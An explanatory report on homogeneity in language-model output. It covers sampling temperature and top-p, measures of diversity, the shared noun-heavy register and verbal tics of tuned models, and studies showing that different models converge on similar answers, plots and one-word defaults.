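# Why different language models sound alike, and what temperature changes

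## What it means for language models to sound alike

When given the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", most language models compare time to a river. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers to this prompt from each of 25 models. The largest group of answers centred on the river, and a smaller one compared time to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that the river also appeared in 80.5% of the answers from 15 newer models.

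A metaphor for time doesn't have to involve a river. A few of the newer models' answers compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle, and these all work. The models' preference for rivers matters because people ask chatbots for ideas as well as facts. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 26,000 real requests that had no single right answer and found that about 15% involved brainstorming. If every product offers the same few suggestions, the people who rely on them may come to have the same few ideas.

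### Two distinctions

The complaint that "AI all sounds the same" runs together several observations, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

Repetition within a model is similarity among one model's repeated answers to the same prompt, while similarity between models is similarity among different models' answers to that prompt. Either can occur without the other. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, each is completely repetitive, but their metaphors never match. If two models instead spread their answers evenly over the same twenty metaphors, neither repeats itself much, but a reader could not tell from a metaphor which model produced it. The distinction matters to a user who is tired of one chatbot's ideas, because switching to a competitor's helps only if the two models differ.

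It also matters whether texts are alike in what they say or in how they say it. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, called these content and form, and designed an experiment to separate them. They paid people to write sets of replies to a question, with either varied or uniform content, and encouraged them to vary the wording in both cases. One question was "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" A set with varied content included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?" A set with uniform content offered five ways of saying "not much". Human raters could tell the two kinds of set apart, but a standard automatic score based on the number of distinct word sequences in a set did not separate them.

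Other scores have the same problem. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found low agreement between measures based on wording and measures based on content. So fifty river metaphors, each phrased differently, can score as varied on wording but repetitive on content.

Form includes sentence patterns, tone and layout as well as vocabulary, and these can change while the content stays roughly the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers train chatbots, gives two answers to a question about sleeping better. The first, in the style of an early model, is one sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark room. The second makes much the same recommendations under headings, with numbered steps, bullet points and a closing rule of thumb. Two models that favour the second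 layout will seem alike to a reader even where their recommendations differ.

### How a chatbot is made

Much of the argument over why models resemble each other is about which stage of training is responsible, so this report describes the stages in order.

Developers begin with pretraining. They take a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model to predict each token as well as possible from the ones before it. (A token is the unit of text a model handles, usually a word or part of a word.) This is the longest stage, and it produces a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. In another of Lambert's examples, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given an unfinished sentence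 about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies the right name, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia.

Instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Developers collect example requests with good answers, mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and train the model on them. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but usually only the answers count toward the training loss, so it does not learn to write the requests. This stage uses much less text than pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this approach, used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million.

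Preference tuning works on whole answers instead of single tokens. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the compared pairs. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style, including preferences that are hard to put into a rule. It is therefore an obvious possible cause of the similar manner of models trained by different companies, though Lambert's description doesn't establish that it is one.

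The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which rewards a model when its answer passes a test, such as whether the result of a mathematics problem is correct. Tülu 3 used it on about 10,000 prompts, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek then used it on a much larger scale to train its reasoning model R1. These tests do not directly reward or penalize a model for describing time as a river.

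In practice, leading developers repeat and interleave these stages, and they publish few details. In several recent recipes, developers train specialist models, each for its own domain, and then train a single final model to reproduce what the specialists do. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew on nine specialists. For most purposes, the important distinction is between a base model, which has only been pretrained, and a tuned model, which has also had instruction tuning and usually preference tuning.

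### How a model draws its text

A tuned model and a base model produce text by the same mechanism. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Once "river" has come up after "Time is a", every later token depends on it, and the rest of the sentence will probably be about flowing, carrying or wearing away stone.

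The conversion from scores to probabilities contains the setting known as temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the model's score for token i, and p_i is the probability of drawing that token. T is the temperature, a positive number that the user or developer chooses. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power, which makes every value positive. The denominator sums over all tokens j in the vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one.

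To illustrate what temperature (T) does, suppose that only four tokens can follow "Time is a" and that the model gives "river" a score of 3, "thief" 2, "teacher" 1 and "candle" 0.

| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 3 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% |
| thief | 2 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| teacher | 1 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| candle | 0 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% |

At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens them, so "river" is drawn nearly nine times in ten. Raising it to 2 flattens them, so "candle" goes from about one draw in thirty to one in ten. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) explains that as T approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top token and the choice becomes deterministic.

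Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of possible next tokens, because dividing every score by the same positive number keeps the scores in the same order. "River" remains the most likely token at any temperature, but its lead shrinks as the temperature rises. It is about 7.4 times as likely as "thief" at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. The ranking of complete answers can change, however, because an answer consists of many draws, each with its own probabilities.

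Many systems add a second control, which most people now call top-p sampling. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced it as nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They observed that a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that fit the context badly. Each is very unlikely, but together they come up often enough to derail a text. Top-p sampling therefore draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, after rescaling those probabilities to add up to one.

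With p = 0.9 and the probabilities in the table, the set contains two tokens at T = 0.5, three at T = 1 and all four at T = 2. The cut-off thus keeps few candidates when one or two tokens are far more probable than the rest, and many when the probability is spread evenly over many reasonable words. Jiang and colleagues sampled their river metaphors at T = 1 and p = 0.9.

Users cannot always control these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores both, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message for temperatures other than 1.

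### Putting numbers on sameness

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text. Texts with related meanings get lists that are close together. Both studies of the river metaphor used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces 1,536 numbers per text by default. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones. To score a set of answers, researchers average the similarity over every pair, so 50 answers require 1,225 comparisons.

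An average similarity score needs a baseline. Random pairs of answers in Jiang and colleagues' data score between 0.1 and 0.2, far below a score of 0.8, but most of those pairs respond to different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues object that two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, so they will score high even when their ideas differ. The score also reflects both content and form, so a style that several models share can raise it.

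Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes. It is the sum of −p_i ln p_i over all outcomes i, which is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options. In the four-token example, this number is about 1.6 at T = 0.5, 2.6 at T = 1 and 3.5 at T = 2. The same calculation works on ideas once someone has labelled which metaphor each answer uses. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model do the labelling, which gave them a measure of variety that does not depend on embeddings.

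### Three disputes

Researchers disagree about how strong the sameness is. Jiang and colleagues report that models repeat themselves heavily and that models from different companies converge on the same ideas, sometimes in the same words. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that one metaphor dominates the answers about time, but they argue that the published evidence doesn't establish a general collapse. They point out that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

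The cause of the similarity is just as unsettled. Jiang and colleagues left the question open, partly because companies keep their training details private. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the shared preferences are already latent in base models after pretraining, and that instruction tuning reveals and amplifies them. Other proposed causes are that preference tuning rewards text that raters find familiar, and that models are trained on text other models wrote. These explanations can all be partly true, so the dispute is about how much each cause contributes.

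A higher temperature may not make models sound less alike. It necessarily makes the draw of each token more varied, but a different token need not bring a different idea. "Time flows like a river" and "Time is a river" differ from the second word on, yet express much the same idea. Tevet and Berant concluded in 2020, from experiments with models of that period, that temperature and similar settings mostly change form rather than content. Experiments are needed to find out whether that still holds for tuned models, and how high the temperature can go before the text stops making sense.

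## The style that tuned models share

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language suited to a particular kind of occasion. A text to a friend, a court judgment and a recipe are written in different registers, with different vocabulary, grammar, tone and layout. Tuned models can write in many registers, but they tend towards a smooth, impersonal, explanatory one.

### Grammar and vocabulary

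In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues tested how well models continue a text in its existing register. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human-written English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, speech and television scripts. They gave each model the first passage, told it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the human author's second passage. They tested six models, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes.

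The researchers counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in every passage. The table shows how often GPT-4o used five of these features, as a multiple of the human rate, with an invented example of each.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | The council approved the plan, *marking a new chapter for the town*. | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | *That the bridge survived* is remarkable. | 2.6 times |
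| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | The *implementation* of the scheme requires *cooperation*. | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | a *clear and practical* guide | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | The road *was closed*. | about half |

All four tuned models favoured the first four features. They used participial clauses at roughly two to five times the human rate and nominalizations at one and a half to two times. The large and small Llama models differed from human writing in much the same ways.

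Tuning changed Llama's style substantially. The base versions used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions moved away from those rates and towards GPT-4o's. Reinhart and colleagues couldn't tell which part of tuning caused the shift, because the companies don't document their tuning in enough detail. The researchers also had no base version of GPT-4o to compare.

The vocabulary shows the same split. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. The larger tuned Llama used "palpable" 47 times as often as people did. The base models' most overused words were mostly accidents. "Deborah" topped the list for the smaller one, largely because a single passage repeated the name 308 times. Reinhart and colleagues object to finding "palpable" and "tapestry" in news reports and academic articles,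 where human writers seldom use them, though a novelist might.

### What happens to a person's draft

Many people meet this style when they ask a chatbot to improve something they wrote. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model to see how each would revise them.

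The students barely changed how often they used each part of speech, with none typically rising or falling by more than 5%. When told to make a general revision, the three models cut pronouns by 40–60%, raised adjectives by 57–90%, and used more nouns. When told to make only minimal edits, they still cut pronouns by 31–56% and raised adjectives by 40–87%.

One student's essay compared self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future*. When told to expand the essay, Gemini removed the film reference and wrote that "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement drives innovation across industries". Its next sentence ended in a participial clause about turning fiction into "a tangible reality".

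In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release and found a similar shift in vocabulary. Plain words such as "use", "good" and "then" had become less common, while "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" had become more common. To check whether models could be responsible, they had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from the earlier period. The rewrites had longer words and a less varied vocabulary. Yet 20 specialists rated them as clearer and more exciting on the whole, so the style is not simply bad writing.

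The style makes different people's writing more alike. Sourati and colleagues examined more than 880,000 texts, and in their experiments rewriting by a model cut the variation in writing complexity by 21–50%, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026). Findings differ on whether rewriting also changes the meaning. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of Sourati's study, reports that the overall meaning survived, but Abdulhai and colleagues found that models altered an essay's conclusions even when asked to correct its grammar.

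### Words that come and go

"Delve" was probably the most famous word that early chatbots overused. It and others, such as "intricate" and "crucial", became much more common in scientific writing after ChatGPT's release. Kobak and colleagues tracked the excess of such words across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, and Wu and colleagues cite the resulting estimate that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. This estimate applies to the whole field, and the word "delve" in a single abstract doesn't prove who wrote it.

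Newer models have mostly dropped these words. *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of academic papers, reports that recent models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". In one of its comparisons, however, every model except GPT-5 nano still strongly preferred "furthermore".

The words that rival companies' models favour may even change at about the same time. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes one group of words that is receding, including verbs for "contribute", "emphasize" and "explore", and another that is still rising. In the five models it tested, use of the two groups varied with the model's year rather than its maker. EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model released in December 2024, favoured the receding words much as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each company's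 model simply has its own preferred vocabulary.

The habit also appears in other languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news text with what journalists had written. In 24 of the 34 languages, the model overused verbs meaning something like "emphasize". The test involved only one model, so it doesn't establish whether other vendors' models do the same. It does suggest that the habit is to point out that something matters, using whatever word each language has for doing so.

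### Contrast formulas

Recent models use "delve" less, but they now often define a thing by saying what it isn't, as in "This is not a setback but an opportunity" or "The goal is clarity, not speed."

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted such formulas in research papers on language technology in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. "Rather than" rose from 0.13 uses per thousand words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. "X, not Y" also rose steeply, but "instead of", which can express the same contrast, became less common. The increase therefore evidently reflects more than a greater need for contrast.

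The researchers then had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For 200 papers from 2019, the human-written originals used "rather than" 0.11 times per thousand words, compared with 0.08 for GPT-4o's versions, 1.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol's and 1.98 for GPT-6 Sol's. Three recent Claude models used it in nearly every paper, but less often than the two newer GPT models. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, used it in a minority of its papers. The formula therefore seems to be common in recent commercial models, but tuning alone doesn't guarantee it.

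It may also be hard to remove. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers after a critical review, "rather than" became slightly rarer, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77 per thousand words. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that the model seldom swapped one form for the other within the same sentence, so the balance shifted across the text as a whole.

A contrast is useful when the reader might believe the thing it rejects. "The problem isn't the battery but the alternator" helps a driver whose car still won't start with a new battery, but the first half is padding if nobody has mentioned the battery. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, applied this test to the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models (GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen) used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. Of 307 uses by models, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, compared with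 33.3% of only 33 human uses.

### Dashes, lists and bold type

Only some models use the em dash, or long dash, often enough to support its reputation as a sign of machine writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 tuned models for thousand-word essays on everyday topics, once with no further instruction and once with an instruction to write flowing prose without headings, lists or bold type. The table shows counts per thousand words for six of these models. "Formatting" covers headings, bullet points, numbered lists and bold type.

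| Model | Dashes, no instruction | Dashes, prose only | Formatting, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 dashes per thousand words, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Even GPT-4.1 was within that range. The number of dashes in a text is therefore weak evidence either way about whether a machine was involved.

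Formatting was much easier to switch off. When given the prose-only instruction, 11 of the 12 models used none. GPT-5.4 used none even without the instruction, a sharp change from GPT-4.1. Essays probably understate how much models use formatting, because people seldom expect bullet points in an essay. The formatted answer about sleep in Lambert's textbook was a reply to a practical question, where a list is more natural.

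Tuning doesn't always add formatting or dashes. Freeburg compared a small Llama model before and after tuning and found 28 pieces of formatting and four dashes in the base model's ten essays, but only five pieces of formatting and no dashes in the tuned model's.

### Why these habits make one register

Several of these habits can appear in a single sentence. Suppose a librarian writes, "We moved story hour to Saturday because parents kept telling us they couldn't come on weekdays. It's been packed ever since." A tuned model's version might read, "The transition to Saturday programming reflects a commitment to accessibility and inclusion, fostering meaningful engagement among local families."

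The second version doesn't mention anyone moving anything or complaining about weekdays. "Transition" and "commitment" replace "we" and "parents", and substitutions like these can give a text more nouns and fewer pronouns. "Meaningful" adds approval but no facts. The participial clause at the end adds a benefit that the librarian never mentioned, and the packed room is left out.

This style is roughly how an organization explains itself to strangers. Like the headings and lists that come with it, it suits a reader who doesn't know the writer and wants general information. Contrast formulas such as "not X but Y" come from teaching, where naming a misconception before correcting it often helps. A chatbot is usually answering a stranger's request for an explanation, so the style fits much of its work. It stands out in a personal essay or a television script, where a human writer would have switched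 to a different style.

The comparison with academic prose is inexact in two ways. First, GPT-4o uses the passive less than people do. The passive is a common way to leave people out of a sentence, but abstract subjects probably make it less necessary, since "the transition reflects" is active and still mentions nobody. Second, the tone isn't neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models increased positive wording in the student essays by 37–54% and negative wording by 24–38%, which makes the result closer to a brochure or a magazine feature than to a journal article.

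Some traits are more common than others. Dense, noun-heavy grammar appeared in both companies' tuned models in Reinhart and colleagues' experiment, and the shift away from pronouns appeared in all three companies' models in the essay experiment. Contrast formulas are widespread among recent commercial models. Dash use and some smaller habits depend heavily on the vendor and version. For instance, the two GPT-4o models used softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, while every version of Llama avoided them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles* describes ChatGPT as detailed and explanatory and Claude as more concise. These differences help a classifier identify which model wrote a text.

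It is less certain how much of the shared grammar remains in the latest models, because Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for releases current in October 2026. The best recent evidence comes from *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), which gave six models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, samples of product reviews by 100 people and told them to write in each person's style. Most models' reviews remained clearly separate from the human ones on a measure of writing style, and each model had its own preferred words and phrases. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the human reviewers, but it had copied many of their sentences and phrases.

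## The case that different models give nearly the same answers

Several groups of researchers argue that chatbots suggest much the same things, whichever company built them. This is a separate claim from saying that they write in the same style. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Emily Wenger, an engineer at the university, considers whether different models will take a creative project in different directions and answers, "This paper basically says no."

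Jiang and colleagues also warn developers who combine several models to get more varied output. They use the term "Artificial Hivemind" for both repetition within a model and similarity between models. They consider similarity between models more serious, because adding more models doesn't fix it.

### Answers to everyday requests

Jiang and colleagues took their 26,000 open-ended requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They started with 37,426 short English requests that users had sent to GPT-4, and used GPT-4o to filter out those with only one right answer. The similarity tests used 100 of the open-ended requests. Three people reviewed each of these to check that it was open-ended, and at least two of the three agreed that it was for 89 of the 100. In about 35% of the ratings, the reviewer estimated that the request had more than 20 reasonable answers.

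The study tested more than 70 models, and its main results cover 25 of them. As with the river metaphors, each model gave 50 answers to each request at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average embedding similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. A sampling method designed to increase variety reduced the repetition but did not remove it. Several leading models of the time repeated themselves more than very small ones did. Average similarity exceeded 0.9 on 61 of the 100 requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51 for GPT-4o, but on only five for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

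Answers from different models were nearly as similar as answers from the same model. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two answers by GPT-4o to the same request had an average similarity of 0.88, and two by the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had 0.86. When one answer came from each model, the average was 0.81. Getting a second answer from DeepSeek instead of asking GPT-4o again therefore adds only slightly more variety, at least on this measure.

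Sometimes the wording matched too. Asked for two or three sentences describing a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Some overlap was inevitable because the request mentioned bold designs, but nothing in it required "elevate" or "without compromising". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success, though they come from one company and may share much of their training.

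Jiang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require deciding what similarity score counts as high. They pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a request and picked the 50 most alike. If each model gave distinctive answers, those 50 should all come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

The models' answers varied only slightly more when a request was more open-ended. Across 42 models, average similarity was 0.800 for requests that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest.

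The researchers acknowledge that they tested only English and that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation. Schaeffer and colleagues apply their objection about shared topics specifically to the 0.8 threshold. The study also didn't compare the models with people, and fifty copywriters describing the same phone case might all have called it sleek too.

### Whether people would vary more

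In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) made that comparison by giving people and models the same three creativity tests. In the Alternate Uses Task, participants list unusual uses for a common object, such as using a book as a doorstop or a fly swatter. In Forward Flow, they start from a given word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each the next that comes to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. All three tests call for short answers in a fixed form, so a shared prose style can't inflate the similarity much.

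The researchers tested 22 models but based their main comparison on seven, each from a different developer, so that closely related models would not distort the result. The seven included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B. The human group was 102 people recruited online. The table shows the average distance between two respondents' answers, which is one minus their embedding similarity, so a higher number means more variety.

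| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Alternate Uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On the full Alternate Uses Task, the gap is 2.2 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Models and people might phrase their uses differently, however, and if every model wrote "making a doorstop", the shared "making" would make their answers score as more similar. The one-word row checks for this effect by restricting the comparison to single words, which cuts the gap by about half, from 0.279 to 0.142. A good part of the original difference may therefore come from the form or length of the answers, but a large difference remains.

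Considered one at a time, the models' answers scored slightly higher on average than people's for originality on Alternate Uses and Divergent Association, and slightly lower on Forward Flow. This helps explain why a user may never notice the similarity between models, since an idea can seem fresh to someone who sees it once even if several other models would have offered it too.

Wenger and Kenett also compared five Llama models with one another and found an average distance of 0.441, against 0.445 for unrelated models on the same objects. Using models from different companies therefore added almost no variety. Changing the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request, had a larger effect. When they told the models to be bold and original and promised $200 for the highest score, the distance on Alternate Uses rose from 0.459 to 0.576. The distance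 between people, who got no such encouragement, was 0.738.

Seven models are a small sample, and all date from 2024 or earlier. Some online participants may have used a chatbot, but that would probably have made the human answers more alike and the gap smaller. Older human data, mostly from before chatbots were common, gave broadly similar results. The work has since appeared in *PNAS Nexus* as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

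The gap also appears on requests more ordinary than creativity tests. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model answers to 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages. The human answers came from a dataset in which about three volunteers had answered each prompt, and the model answers came from 23 models whose weights anyone can download. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, against 0.657 for answers from two different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque.

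That gap of 0.093 is harder to interpret than Wenger and Kenett's, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and found that length didn't explain the repetition within each model. They report no such check for the comparison between models.

### Matching words and matching plots

All of these results rely on embeddings. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking for one-word answers, which either match or don't. Parikh gave 96 prompts to 105 models from more than twenty developers. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. Most prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt up to eight times, each time in a new conversation, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1.0. Parikh collected the answers between July and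 early October 2026.

"Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word accounted for at least 80% of the answers, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. Agreement was weaker where no example stands out, as with virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23%.

One prompt named no category and asked the models to pick a word. They picked "serendipity" 46% of the time. They can't have been choosing the most familiar word, because "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 different words they gave.

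When a model did not give the most common answer, it tended to give the same alternative as the others. Of the condiment answers other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Answers were also similar when the prompt asked for something unusual. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced durian 44% of the time, and the three most common fruits made up 84% of the answers.

Parikh also scored each model by how predictable its answers were from the other models' answers. The score is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability of the model's answer, estimated from the pooled answers of all the other models. An answer that half of the other models give scores 1 bit, and each additional bit means the answer is half as common. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conformist at 1.00 bits. Microsoft's Phi-4, at 5.30, typically gave answers with a probability of about one in forty.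 The large companies' mainstream assistants clustered at the conformist end, while lightly tuned models and models tuned to play a persona were the most distinctive. The agreement isn't an effect of including many small or obscure models, since it was, if anything, slightly stronger among the 87 models from the larger developers.

People also have favourite examples. For one set of norms, psychologists asked American students around 2004 to list as many members of a category as they could, and noted which one each student wrote first. Parikh could compare the students with the models on 20 categories. The top answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of the students' first responses. For trees, oak was 95% of the models' answers and 31% of the students'. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States first, while the models'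 answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

Those percentages count every model up to eight times, so they mix repetition within a model with similarity between models. Parikh therefore also counted each model only once, using its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer then accounted for 75% of the models' answers, compared with 34% among people, so answers are similar between models as well as within them.

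The one-word instruction doesn't seem to create the agreement. When Parikh dropped it and took the first answer each model settled on, oak still led with 95%. The instruction can change which answer is most common, though. Picasso was the most common painter when models had to use one word, and Vincent van Gogh when they didn't. A more serious limit is that naming a tree doesn't require originality, so a user loses little if every model says "oak". The census is strong evidence that models share defaults, but weaker evidence that they would share ideas in a task that calls for invention.

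Fiction is such a task. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 of them, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 18 he told him to take the second right. A bakery served as a landmark in 16.

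To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues cut stories into short segments. They had a model write 20 new continuations from each point in a story, and GPT-4 judged whether each continuation contained an event like the one in a later segment. They combined the results into a uniqueness score for each segment i:

SG_i = −Σ_j λ^j log p_ij / Σ_j λ^j

Here p_ij is the share of continuations written from only the first j segments that contain an event like segment i. The sums run over every j before i. The constant λ is 0.9, which gives more weight to continuations written from less of the story. An event therefore gets a low score if a model often generates it from the opening alone.

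One prompt had a police investigator in 1989 find a 2016 Toyota wrapped around a lamp post. In GPT-4's story, the investigator finds a driver in the car and later visits a scientist's laboratory. The driver appeared repeatedly in continuations generated from the opening alone, while the laboratory appeared only once the model was given most of the story. The driver is therefore less distinctive than the laboratory, even though the premise is odd.

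Xu and colleagues scored how unusual the plots were in 100 human-written stories, half from a Reddit forum and half from summaries of television episodes, and in stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B wrote from the same prompts. The human stories scored much higher. To check whether the two models shared plots, the researchers scored 40 of Llama's stories against continuations by GPT-4. If the models' plots were different, Llama's scores should have risen a lot. They rose by only 0.6 for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts, while the gap between human stories and Llama's was more than 6.

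This is good evidence that GPT-4 and Llama 3 invented similar events, but it covers only two models, both now old. The continuations also used a top-p of 0.5, which limits a model to its most likely words and probably made similar events more frequent. Xu and colleagues compared human stories with continuations by models, so a high score means that a person wrote something a model wouldn't. They didn't test how often two people would come up with the same plot.

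### Whether the sameness is growing

If models were alike only because the technology was young, newer releases should be becoming less alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman, Wenger and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Every model answered the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects and the 100 everyday requests from Jiang and colleagues' study, with temperature and top-p both set to 1.0.

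The researchers sorted the models by release date into nine groups. Within each group, they measured the distance between the answers of models from different companies, then fitted a straight line to the results. Some companies release many more models than others, so the researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing one model per company in each group.

The line sloped downwards in all 1,000 runs on both sets of prompts. On Alternate Uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On everyday requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, with most of the decline since 2025. Wenger and Kenett, who used the same embedding model, found that people differed by 0.738 on Alternate Uses. By this rough comparison, models in 2023 were already far closer together than people, and they have moved closer since.

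The decline on Alternate Uses is about a fifth of the starting distance, on a test that explicitly asks for unexpected answers. The decline on everyday requests is much smaller. A user could hardly notice it, and it would matter mainly if it continued.

Patel and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. They took one answer per model and prompt, which is enough for an average across many models but gives little information about the range of answers any single model can give. Their method can't detect hidden links between companies, such as shared training data or one model's training on another's output. Some of the everyday requests also overlap, including two about the film *Zootopia*. They list answer length among the checks still to do. Length could matter on Alternate Uses, where they embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text. If newer models write longer lists, the lists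 may score as more alike even if the ideas are no less varied.

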